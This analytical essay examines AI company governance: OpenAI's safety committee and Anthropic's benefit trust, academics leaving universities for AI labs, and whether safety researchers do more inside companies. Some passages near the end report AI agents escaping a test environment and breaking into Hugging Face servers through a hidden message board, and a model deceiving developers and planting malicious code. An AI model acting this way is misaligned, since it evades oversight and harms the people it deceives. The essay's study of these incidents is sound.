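Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, see the episode as an example of a wider problem. They study "mission guardians", people who can overrule a company's investors to protect its purpose. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes their main precedent, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever accepted independent directors with power over the brand's social mission. In 2021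 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode them and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

Fried thinks OpenAI's directors did similar damage to their own cause. They doubted Altman could be trusted to lead a safe company, and he kept his job while they and several leading safety researchers left. That describes the result fairly, but it is less clear that safety was the reason for Altman's dismissal. WilmerHale attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about OpenAI's products, and former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them. These explanations overlap, because a board can't judge whether products are safe if it can't believe what its chief executive says.

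The board also made its own position worse. According to WilmerHale, it acted quickly, without warning important partners, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The four directors told staff and investors that he was untrustworthy but would not say what he had done. A documented case might have kept some staff on the board's side, though probably not enough.

The directors gave way on Altman's return, but in exchange he stayed off the board until March 2024 and accepted the investigation.

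### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, at first with Altman as a member. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter became chair. Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had joined the board a month earlier. He has published widely on how to get around AI models' safety training, so he can question a company's test results in a way few directors could.

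OpenAI's safety and security committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors. Under the settlement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee is part of the Foundation's board and can require safety measures before a model is released or halt the release, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

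Kolter sits on the Foundation's board. He can attend the company's board meetings as an observer but is not a member, so he has no duty to help the business make money.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever used its veto. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask OpenAI to delay a release until the company had dealt with particular risks, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. A delay doesn't by itself show that the committee intervened. In July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model, which anybody can download, so that OpenAI could run more safety tests. He did not mention the committee, which may have demanded the delay, supported it or had nothing to do with it.

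A veto can be effective even if nobody uses it, because engineers who know that Kolter will read the test results have a reason to fix problems beforehand. But a committee that approved everything would leave the same public record. OpenAI could help outsiders tell the difference, without revealing anything about the models, by publishing how many releases the committee reviewed in a year and how often it asked for changes.

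Fried doubts that the new arrangement would hold up any better than the old one in a conflict. He told Gioino that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, and he says Altman chose the current board himself. The second claim is too strong, since D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and stayed on. But the overlap is a problem for the committee, because if Kolter blocked a lucrative model, he would answer to a Foundation board made up mostly of the company's own directors. Fried also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if it gets in the way of a stock market listing.

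In 2026 Paul Christiano, Karnofsky's former housemate, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He has also tested frontier models for the US government. The Foundation made him a non-voting observer on the company's board and described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He called alignment a difficult, unsolved problem, a blunter assessment than companies usually include when announcing a new director.

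### Anthropic's trust elects most of the board

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust has seats for five trustees, and its rules aim to keep them from having any financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It holds a special class of stock, Class T, which pays no dividends and offers no other financial gain, but carries the right to elect and remove directors. The number of directors the trust could elect grew in stages as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, and is now four out of seven.

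The trustees choose their own successors, who serve one-year terms. This protects them from executives and investors who might want friendlier trustees. It also means that no outsider can replace a trustee who does the job badly, unless the unpublished parts of the trust agreement allow it.

Anthropic's trust has the right to elect a majority of the company's board, but its appointees did not hold a majority in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The trust had elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and apparently Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Dario and Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi held the other three filled seats. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps resigned.

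That left three directors on each side, and under Anthropic's certificate of incorporation the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks a tie. So for about five months, the directors the trust had elected could not have outvoted the founders and Razavi. Narasimhan had joined only in April, so by this count the trust's four directors had served together for no more than a few weeks. The trustees could have filled the seat at any time, and their delay suggests that they did not expect a conflict.

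Trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders, and the company has to tell them in advance about certain actions, including handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else or transferring control. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examines an earlier version of the company's rules. Under that version, the trust had five calendar days to act before a deal involving half or more of the voting power, which is enough time to replace a few directors but too little to understand a complicated sale.

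Accounts of the trust's power differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the listing documents give the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. The two accounts are compatible if the trust works through the board. Trustees who object to a plan can urge their directors to vote against it and replace those who won't. But each director has a legal duty to use their own judgement, so the trustees can't give them orders.

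### What the listing changed

Anthropic's stock market listing gave the founders a separate source of control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that the seven co-founders own jointly. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of about 17 billion. The founders therefore hold just over half of the votes with about a tenth of the shares. If most of them can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The Class F share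 lapses once the group that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

It is harder to establish who can overrule the trust. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors, according to Fried and Reiter. loops found no such provision in the certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz reads the listing documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees have a class of stock for purposes like this, and it votes on only a few matters.

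If that reading is right, the main check on the trustees has moved from investors to the people who run the company. Fried thought the investors' power made the arrangement workable, because trustees who could lose their positions would avoid provoking a crisis. The new version should protect the trust better from shareholders who want faster releases, since investors such as Amazon and Google mostly hold shares without votes. But the trustees would be in a weak position if they thought Anthropic's leaders were taking too great a risk and the staff disagreed. Anthropic's staff may be able to vote, while OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get their chief executive back.

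Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. That could be decades away, and the trustees will have changed many times by then.

### Stopping a release next month

The table compares the bodies on four points that matter when a company is about to do something dangerous.

| Body | Who appoints members | What they can find out | What they can block | Who can remove them |
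|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, November 2023 | The existing directors | Company records, and whatever executives tell them | Any decision, by majority vote | The other directors |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Safety briefings; Kolter and Christiano also observe the company's board | The release of a model | The Foundation's board |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Advance notice of certain actions, and what they learn as advisers | Nothing directly; it elects four of seven directors | The other trustees, by not re-electing them; founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust |

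Suppose a company plans to release a model next month and one of its researchers finds a serious fault. Kolter's committee could stop the release at its next meeting if someone told it about the fault. Anthropic's trustees would first have to convince their directors or replace them, and those directors would then have to win a vote. If the trust's fourth seat were still empty, the trust's directors would also need the vote of one of the other three, because Amodei could break a tie against them.

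Over several years the trust might matter more. Before any dispute begins, it can choose directors who care about safety, and those directors can replace the chief executive. The committee has more power to stop the company, but it can't choose who runs it unless the rest of the Foundation's board agrees.

Neither has faced a crisis like that of November 2023 under its present rules. Staff would be less likely to resign over a veto on one model than over the dismissal of a popular chief executive, so OpenAI's committee may be able to use its narrow power more safely than the old board could use its broader power.

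### A small pool

Christiano was also one of the Anthropic trust's first trustees. He stepped down in April 2024 to head AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Within about three years, he helped oversee Anthropic, evaluated frontier models for the government and joined the body that oversees OpenAI. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, had left the trust four months before Christiano to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

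Few people understand alignment well enough to challenge a frontier company's researchers, and most of them have worked for one of the companies or with people who do. When one of them joins a board, another institution also loses some of their work. Christiano remained an adviser at the government's AI standards centre, but he agreed to stay out of all its work on OpenAI and all its model evaluations. The government therefore lost one of its most experienced evaluators from the work he had been doing.

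Trustees can also move into the company they oversee. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. But rules against owning shares do little about the prospect of a well-paid job there, which a waiting period between the two roles would address more directly.

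In its listing documents, Anthropic names AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four people in office that October had made a career in it. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

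The fourth is Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. He has not worked for any of the frontier companies, which should make it easier for him to disagree with them. He uses AI in his research every day, but he will depend more than Christiano did on Anthropic's staff to explain what might be going wrong inside a model.

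## What do universities and independent research lose?

When a professor joins a frontier company, students lose a teacher, and the public may never see the papers the professor would have written at the university. The department's graduates may found fewer start-ups, and governments may find it harder to get advice from an expert with no stake in the answer. Researchers have measured the effect on start-ups fairly carefully, but the claims about independent criticism rest mainly on statements from a few well-placed people.

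### Teachers who leave, and who replaces them

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2022, published in the Journal of Finance in 2024), Gofman and Jin used LinkedIn profiles to identify 211 AI professors at North American universities who took a company job or founded a start-up between 2004 and 2018. Only one did so in 2004, compared with 40 in 2018. Seventy of the 211 also kept a university post, so their students did not lose them altogether.

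The professors who left also became more prominent over time. They accounted for around 5% of the citations to AI professors at their former universities from 2005 to 2011, and almost 19% by 2018.

Universities also lose staff who are not professors. Uber hired roughly 40 researchers from Carnegie Mellon's robotics programme in 2015, according to Ruff's *From Campus to Community Part Two* (2026). In Gofman and Jin's data, Uber hired only six professors from all universities over 15 years, so most of the 40 were probably postdocs, engineers and other staff. A count of professors misses these people, though doctoral students rely on them for much of their everyday help.

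Universities can fill some of the gaps. Ruff cites the 2026 AI Index, which found that the recent increase in new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into academic jobs. In 2022, only a fifth of new graduates took such jobs. *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) reports that universities are also competing for philosophers who specialise in AI, although the job market for other humanities scholars is bleak.

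But a new assistant professor can't immediately replace someone who has run a laboratory for 20 years, and a student halfway through a doctorate may find that nobody left in the department knows the subject. According to 张, Joey Gonzalez of Berkeley told The Information that the knock-on effects of this year's departures are far more serious than most people realise. He may be right, but checking would mean comparing how many students finish their doctorates, and how long they take, in departments that did and didn't lose professors. The closest anyone has come is to look at what students did after they graduated.

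### Start-ups that graduates did not found

If professors teach students things that a founder needs to know, graduates of a department that has lost professors should found fewer AI companies. To test this, Gofman and Jin took 84 universities and counted the people who graduated between 2010 and 2018 and went on to found an AI start-up, 504 in all. For each year's graduates they calculated a departure rate, which is the share of the university's AI professors who left each year, averaged over the years before graduation. They then estimated:

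*ln(1 + founders) = β × departure rate + university effect + year effect + ranking effect*

The university effect accounts for some universities, such as those near Silicon Valley, always producing more founders. The year effect accounts for recent graduates having had less time to start a company. The coefficient *β* then shows whether a university produces fewer founders than it normally would after losing an unusually large share of its professors.

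| Who left, and when | Graduates who founded AI start-ups | Early funding for those start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured professors, 4–6 years before graduation | Fewer | 20% lower |
| Tenured professors, 1–3 years before graduation | No clear effect | 17% lower, but no clear effect without master's graduates |
| Untenured professors | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The percentages are for a rise of one standard deviation in the departure rate. Gofman and Jin estimate that such a rise in tenured departures over the whole six years is associated with about 5% fewer founders. At a university with eight AI professors, the departure of one tenured professor during those years would be a rise of that size.

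The 5% applies to the number of founders plus one, because the model adds one to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The average university in the sample produced two AI founders every three years, so it would lose about one founder every 12 years.

The effect on funding is much larger. For each standard deviation increase in faculty departures, equivalent here to one tenured professor leaving a department of 28 over three years, a start-up raised $1.66 million less, compared with an average of $8.32 million. It is hard to believe that losing one professor in 28 reduces every later start-up's funding by a fifth. Funding figures were available for only 276 of the AI start-ups, so the direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size.

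Gofman and Jin acknowledge that nobody can remove professors from universities at random, so they looked for patterns that other explanations would struggle to fit. The most persuasive pattern is that AI professors' departures had no measurable effect on how many graduates founded other kinds of software company. A university in general decline would probably have produced fewer founders of both AI and other software companies. The effect was also strongest for departures of deep-learning specialists and of tenured professors at top-ten departments, and it appeared among master's and doctoral graduates but not clearly among undergraduates. A professor's own expertise should matter most in these cases.

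Gofman and Jin found no sign that fewer good students enrolled at universities that professors had left. They traced 424 doctoral students who had won prestigious fellowships early in their studies.

Their argument from timing is weaker. They assume that a professor who left four to six years before a student graduated had gone before the student arrived. That holds for a master's student, but an American doctorate can take up to seven years. About a quarter of the founders had doctorates, and many of them would already have been in the department when the professor left.

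Departing professors may also have hired graduates who would otherwise have started companies. Gofman and Jin doubt this, because the most recent departures should then have had the largest effect, and they didn't. Professors might need a few years at a company before they can hire many people, but Gofman and Jin reply that the star professors ran laboratories from the start. Yann LeCun did at Facebook, but few of the 149 professors who took company jobs were in his position. If hiring does explain part of the result, those graduates learned what they needed and used it at the companies that hired them.

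Of the 211 professors who left, 62 founded AI start-ups, which raised an average of $23 million in less than two years. Gofman and Jin did not assess whether the economy gained or lost overall. Their count of departures ends four years before ChatGPT's release.

### What company researchers may publish

Akcigit and colleagues found that academics who move permanently to industry publish about 65% fewer papers a year on average. Some may be glad to stop writing papers, but others need permission to publish.

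In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules for publishing research. The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers about generative AI now wait six months before publication, and researchers often have to persuade several staff members that a paper is worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher from the report who could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

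DeepMind also stops some papers from being published (ITdaily, *Gemini Above All*). Former researchers said it had held back work that showed Google's models doing worse than others, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News, *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*).

Suppressing unfavourable results does more damage than delaying them. Suppose a company compares its model with a rival's on ten tests, wins six, and publishes only those six results. Each published result is accurate, but someone who reads them all will think the company's model always wins.

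According to *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that the new process tells researchers early on what they can publish, which saves them wasted work, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year. That number shows that DeepMind still shares research, but not that it shares unflattering results. All these articles draw on one newspaper report, so their evidence is the testimony of a handful of scientists. That testimony is fairly good because the scientists were describing rules they had worked under, and DeepMind defends the process without denying that it exists.

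Brad Carson's account is harder to assess. He told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, chairs a super PAC (a political spending group) backed by Anthropic and employees of leading AI firms, so he has no obvious reason to make the whole industry look bad. But he did not name the companies or say how many papers he had seen, and outsiders can't tell whether the companies blocked the papers because their conclusions were awkward, they gave away secrets, or they weren't very good.

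Carson thinks such limits are to be expected, and compares them to the limits Exxon would place on an employee writing about climate change. He doesn't blame the companies, which he says are "not in the business of truth-telling", but he considers the limits a loss to society.

Companies also publish research that nobody else could do, such as OpenAI's study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Jack Clark of Anthropic has said that the company's research improves the information available to everyone, including when the results reflect badly on AI. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's effects on workers, told Tiku she was confident that the economists who had just joined Anthropic and Google would push to make more data public. She also thought it would be a loss if they could no longer speak freely, because few experts both understand the technology and have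 the public's trust.

One researcher's ties to a company could both help and harm independent research. An economist might persuade a company to release a valuable dataset and, in return for access to it, say nothing in public about whether the company should face higher taxes. Counting papers would not reveal the gain in available data or the loss of the economist's public comment.

### Open models and open software

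Academics can run an open model on their own computers, and examine and modify it without asking a company. 张 reports that Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college, fears that losing researchers to companies with closed models will make the West less able to compete with China in open ones.

Two of this year's recruits are examples of what she means. One of Sanmi Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model, before Koyejo went to Meta. Rahul Jain was working on reinforcement learning for small open models before he joined Google DeepMind. Neither project has necessarily stopped, since a student can continue without a supervisor and Jain is only on leave.

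Recruitment may harm open software more than open models. Ruff, who chairs the board of the Linux Foundation, points out that open-source projects often need an academic to stay in one place for years. As a graduate student, Sage Weil spent years on Ceph, a system for storing data across many computers. Spark and Ray, which companies use to spread large computations over many machines, came from Berkeley laboratories that planned five years ahead. If the people who would build the next such system leave after two years, the company that hires them may keep it proprietary.

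Gofman and Jin's study is weak evidence of a crisis in open source, though Ruff offers it as the clearest. Gofman and Jin counted start-ups, most of which presumably sold closed products. A better test would be to follow open-source projects whose academic leaders moved to companies and check whether anyone still maintained them two years later.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, is a company, which also complicates Chayes's worry about China. Whether the West has strong open models may depend more on what its companies choose to release than on how many professors stay at Berkeley. Universities matter more for fully open models, such as the Swiss model Apertus, whose training data is open too.

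### Criticising a possible employer

The companies may influence academics who never join them. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that just knowing technology companies are hiring can restrict what researchers study and which policies they recommend. He said that most of the people on the floor of his old office at MIT had some idea of a future at Anthropic.

A doctoral student might have ideas for two papers, one on a flaw in a common safety test and one on why companies should pay for any harm their models cause. She writes the first because she thinks job interviewers would like it more. Nobody has asked her to drop the second idea, and readers of her work wouldn't know she'd had it.

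Casper knows the people he is describing, but this is his impression, and he gave no examples of work that anyone had dropped. The incentive can also encourage criticism. Ben Levinstein showed that two methods for detecting a language model's beliefs did not work, and Anthropic later hired him. A company that needs to find faults in its own models has good reason to recruit people who find them. The pressure Casper describes is therefore probably stronger on policy recommendations than on technical research.

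In May 2026 Casper announced on social media that he would never work for a Big Tech company. The pledge gives lawmakers a reason to trust that he isn't seeking a job at one, though nothing enforces it. He would still accept money that came from AI companies through a third party. He mentioned the uncertainty over federal science funding and said it was hard to do AI research without ever touching something questionable. A year earlier, in *Smokescreen* (2025), he had compared corporate capture of AI research with the tobacco industry's tactics.

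Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, looked at company influence more generally by comparing academic and company researchers across about 9,250 AI papers with published code. Purely academic teams still wrote most of the literature and worked differently from company teams. But teams that mixed academics and company researchers chose questions and methods closer to industry's, and their papers and code did better. Companies may have made the academics work more like them, or may have picked partners who already did.

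Houssard also cites research by Klinger and by Frank finding that AI studies, especially those with company authors, increasingly concentrated on a few tasks and methods. These findings describe what researchers study and how, but they don't show whether company money changes their conclusions. Someone could test this by comparing what academics with and without funding from AI companies conclude about a question on which many have published, such as whether AI is reducing employment. Testing Casper's claim would require comparing the policy recommendations academics made before taking company jobs with those of similar colleagues who stayed in academia.

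Independence also has a drawback, because outsiders know less. Bharat Chandar, of Stanford, and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warn that expertise is gathering in a "Silicon Tower" whose occupants use models months ahead of those available to everyone else. A professor who turns down a company job can speak freely about its next model but may not see it until it goes on sale. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argue that universities are finding it harder to examine, reproduce or dispute the workings of closed systems.

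Independent research can also happen outside universities. Much AI safety work has moved to non-profits as well as companies, partly because they have more resources and can move faster, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Students lose out when a professor leaves for a non-profit, but the professor may still criticise the companies.

### What might help

**Public compute.** The US National Science Foundation has committed $457 million over ten years to a computing facility at the University of Texas at Austin. *Building the AI-Forward Research University* (Kothari, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the largest academic computing commitment in US history and says that one big cloud company spends about as much within weeks. Alphabet plans to spend more than that per day, on average, in 2026.

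Universities can't match that, but they could still do much more than they do now. In a 2024 survey that Ruff cites, most academic AI researchers had access to only a few of the specialised chips, and a large majority could not run the experiments they wanted. More public compute would make some of their research possible, but it is less certain to keep them in universities, because a company could still offer them far more. Britain opened its Isambard-AI supercomputer in 2025, so researchers could soon check whether British academics have become less likely to leave.

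Chesterman and Loy think universities should stop trying to compete at the frontier and concentrate on evaluating AI and checking other people's results. That would take less compute, but academics would need access to the companies' models, which having a supercomputer would not give them.

In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, Sanders and Schneier argue that universities should pay doctoral students and postdocs more and limit raises for famous professors. If a university paid one famous professor $100,000 less than it otherwise would, it could give ten doctoral students another $10,000 each, raising a typical stipend from $40,000 to $50,000. A raise of that size would hardly matter to a student with a seven-figure offer, but it might persuade someone choosing between a postdoc and an ordinary software job to stay in academia.

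Most of the academics who leave are young, so the money would go to roughly the right group. But Gofman and Jin found that start-ups were harmed only when tenured professors left, above all at the top departments. Limiting the pay of famous professors could drive those people out. Sanders and Schneier support their proposal with evidence that good research comes from teams, but they don't cite a university that has tried the proposal.

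They also want universities to count advice to governments, public engagement and open-source software when deciding whom to promote. The best evidence for this is indirect. Researchers in industry accept lower salaries for jobs that let them publish, so they evidently value recognition. Houssard cites studies in which much of the code that academics shared was badly maintained or didn't work, and links this to careers that depend on papers. If promotion committees rewarded maintenance, academics would probably do more of it. This would cost little to try, but it wouldn't help tenured professors who want more chips.

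Many universities already make professors on leave return or resign after about two years. A strict deadline won't bring back a professor who prefers the company, but it lets the department fill the post permanently, which may help students more than waiting. Limits vary between universities, so researchers should be able to compare how many professors return under each set of rules. It would also be useful to know whether students do better when a professor keeps a part-time post, as 70 professors in Gofman and Jin's data did.

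**Disclosure.** According to Tiku, Chad Jones, Alexander Imas, Anton Korinek and Jacob Tsimerman were all on leave from their universities when they joined or prepared to join AI companies, so each could still truthfully sign an article as a professor. If authors had to name any AI company that employs or funds them, readers would know about the connection, but they would still not know which results an employer had refused to release.

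Casper is concerned about jobs that people hope to get, which ordinary disclosure rules don't cover. A journal could ask authors whether they had applied to an AI company or discussed a job with one in the past year. That would catch a professor who was negotiating with Anthropic while advising Congress, but not a student who hasn't applied yet.

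## Do safety researchers achieve more inside a company or outside?

Jacob Tsimerman, the University of Toronto mathematician who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, is joining OpenAI because AI frightens him. A year earlier he had co-written a paper on "omnicidal" futures, in which AI kills most or all of humanity. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) reports that he had also stopped taking graduate students who weren't engaging with AI, because he could not be sure mathematics had a future. He chose a company because he sees AI safety as the most important question of our time and thinks the best place for him to work on it is inside a machine-learning laboratory, according to *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (Rieger, 2026).

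Others who worry about AI have drawn the opposite conclusion. Stephen Casper had pledged two months earlier never to work for a Big Tech company. Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* reports that Tsimerman's decision drew harsh criticism.

Tsimerman gave his reason in a sentence, but the usual case for working inside rests on three premises:

- The models that matter are inside the companies, so outsiders cannot study them in time.
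- People on the staff can change what the company does.
- If a worried researcher turns down the job, someone less worried will take it.

### Who can study the models?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About 1,200 of the agents had used an internal software tool as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages. The agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to Transformer, so no professor could have studied it beforehand. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit, investigate afterwards, and they published their own findings.

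Bharat Chandar and Frazier report that for every day the median OpenAI researcher works, AI agents do the equivalent of another 3.1 days. They chose to stay in universities because they think society is losing the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. But their figure gives safety researchers a reason to join a company, since nobody outside can use the newest agents.

How much researchers need access to unreleased models depends on their subject. Chandar studies employment and Frazier studies law, and neither needs such access for most of that work. Tsimerman wants to apply mathematicians' formal languages and verification methods, which can prove step by step that a system meets a stated requirement. He could develop these methods in Toronto on open models, but he needs a company's permission to test them on the models he is afraid of.

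Outsiders can still find serious faults in models that are already on sale. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model created fake identities to deceive software developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. It carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. It often appeared to know that it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real. The institute published its findings late, after OpenAI had released the model, but customers and lawmakers could then read them.

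The companies also decide how large the insiders' advantage is. Anthropic has run a pilot that gave outside researchers real data on how people use Claude, and is considering whether it can expand the pilot without compromising users' privacy. Researchers who join a company for access can also lose it in a reorganisation. When Google moved its AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into the department that handles lobbying and public policy, employees feared that the team would see less of the work on Gemini.

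### What have insiders stopped?

The best-documented case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

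OpenAI made a real sacrifice. It announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The company also named the faults its tests had found, which gave outsiders about as clear a link between safety work and a release decision as they ever get.

It is less clear who made the decision. Jain's team may have insisted, Altman may have needed no persuading, or the board's safety committee may have used its veto. OpenAI was also under pressure after a series of incidents with its agents. It still intends to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it works on the faults, so its staff delayed the project and secured repairs but did not end it.

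A month earlier, OpenAI had paused another model's training run until it could add security measures, because of "troubling signs" during the run that only someone with access to it could have noticed.

Alex Turner had less success at Google DeepMind. His *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, describes how he tried to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. He asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, for help over lunch. He wrote a set of limits and oversight rules for government contracts in his own time, and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. Senior managers insisted that Google would not give in to the Pentagon. When people stopped replying, he messaged the chief executive. By his account, nobody evaluated his proposal, Google quietly signed, and he resigned.

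This is only Turner's side of the story, and he considers the objection that the Pentagon would have refused his terms anyway. He also had no failed test to show anyone, whereas Jain's team had measured a particular model at a company that already accepted that such measurements matter. Turner was asking executives to give up a government customer on ethical grounds, and the decision was not his to make. Insiders probably have the most influence where the company already agrees that their results matter, and much less over whom it sells to or how fast it moves.

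Turner's outside allies did not help much either, which suggests that a university job does not make people speak up. He had tried to rally prominent AI researchers at a conference, including Yoshua Bengio, and he criticises them for their silence.

Former employees tend to describe objections that failed. New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. According to 虎嗅网's summary, staff found that leaders listened carefully, promised to change and then did nothing. People who got what they wanted are less likely to resign and give interviews, so eight departures can't show how often objections fail, while company announcements tend to favour successes.

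### Do they use the influence they have?

Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI in 2024, wrote in August 2026 that almost everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic, except perhaps a dozen executives, should be seen as a cog. He told those who stay to gain influence that they were "almost definitely too scared to wield that influence in ways that matter".

A researcher might not object to a small risk because doing so would use up goodwill that she may need for a large one. When a slightly larger risk comes up, she has more goodwill, more unvested shares and more friends on the team to lose, so she waits again. She could put off objecting for five years without ever deciding to give up.

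Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, puts more of the blame on the companies. He says they are "rationalizing why they need to win" and will keep doing so even as the danger to everybody becomes more obvious. If he is right, better evidence of danger may not slow a company, because executives who believe their rivals are more reckless can treat every new risk as another reason to beat them.

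The cancelled Astra release counts against the strongest version of Kokotajlo's view, since OpenAI let a competitor go ahead. It counts less against Ngo's view, because Ngo asks whether anyone would do something the company had not asked for, and the people who tested the model were doing what the company paid them to do.

In July, some employees of frontier companies signed an open letter calling for the United States to build the means to pause or slow AI development. Tsimerman wrote that he was happy to see it. Signing took some courage, but the signatories were asking the government to act and could continue their own work in the meantime.

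In October 2026 Bengio, who had helped OpenAI choose its first recruits, addressed an open letter titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He concedes that insiders have vastly more information and resources, but argues that their safety work is failing to slow a dangerous race, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

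He quotes Jacob Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and concentrated on making their own part of it as safe as possible. Those colleagues may be right that one resignation would change nothing. But people who wanted to keep their jobs would also believe this, and Bengio admits he reasoned that way himself for years.

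Bengio has an interest in the answer because he is recruiting for LawZero, his Montreal non-profit, which tries to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, a large sum for a safety group but about what Anthropic spends on its staff in eleven or twelve days. LawZero gives worried researchers an alternative to working at an AI company, which few had when OpenAI started hiring.

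### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Insiders can also take what they know to an outside evaluator, which combines their access with the evaluator's independence. A dispute at OpenAI shows how risky this can be.

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter on 8 October, the three denied mishandling anything. They addressed the letter to several of OpenAI's oversight groups, including the committee that can halt a release, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

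OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what the information was or which policies it meant.

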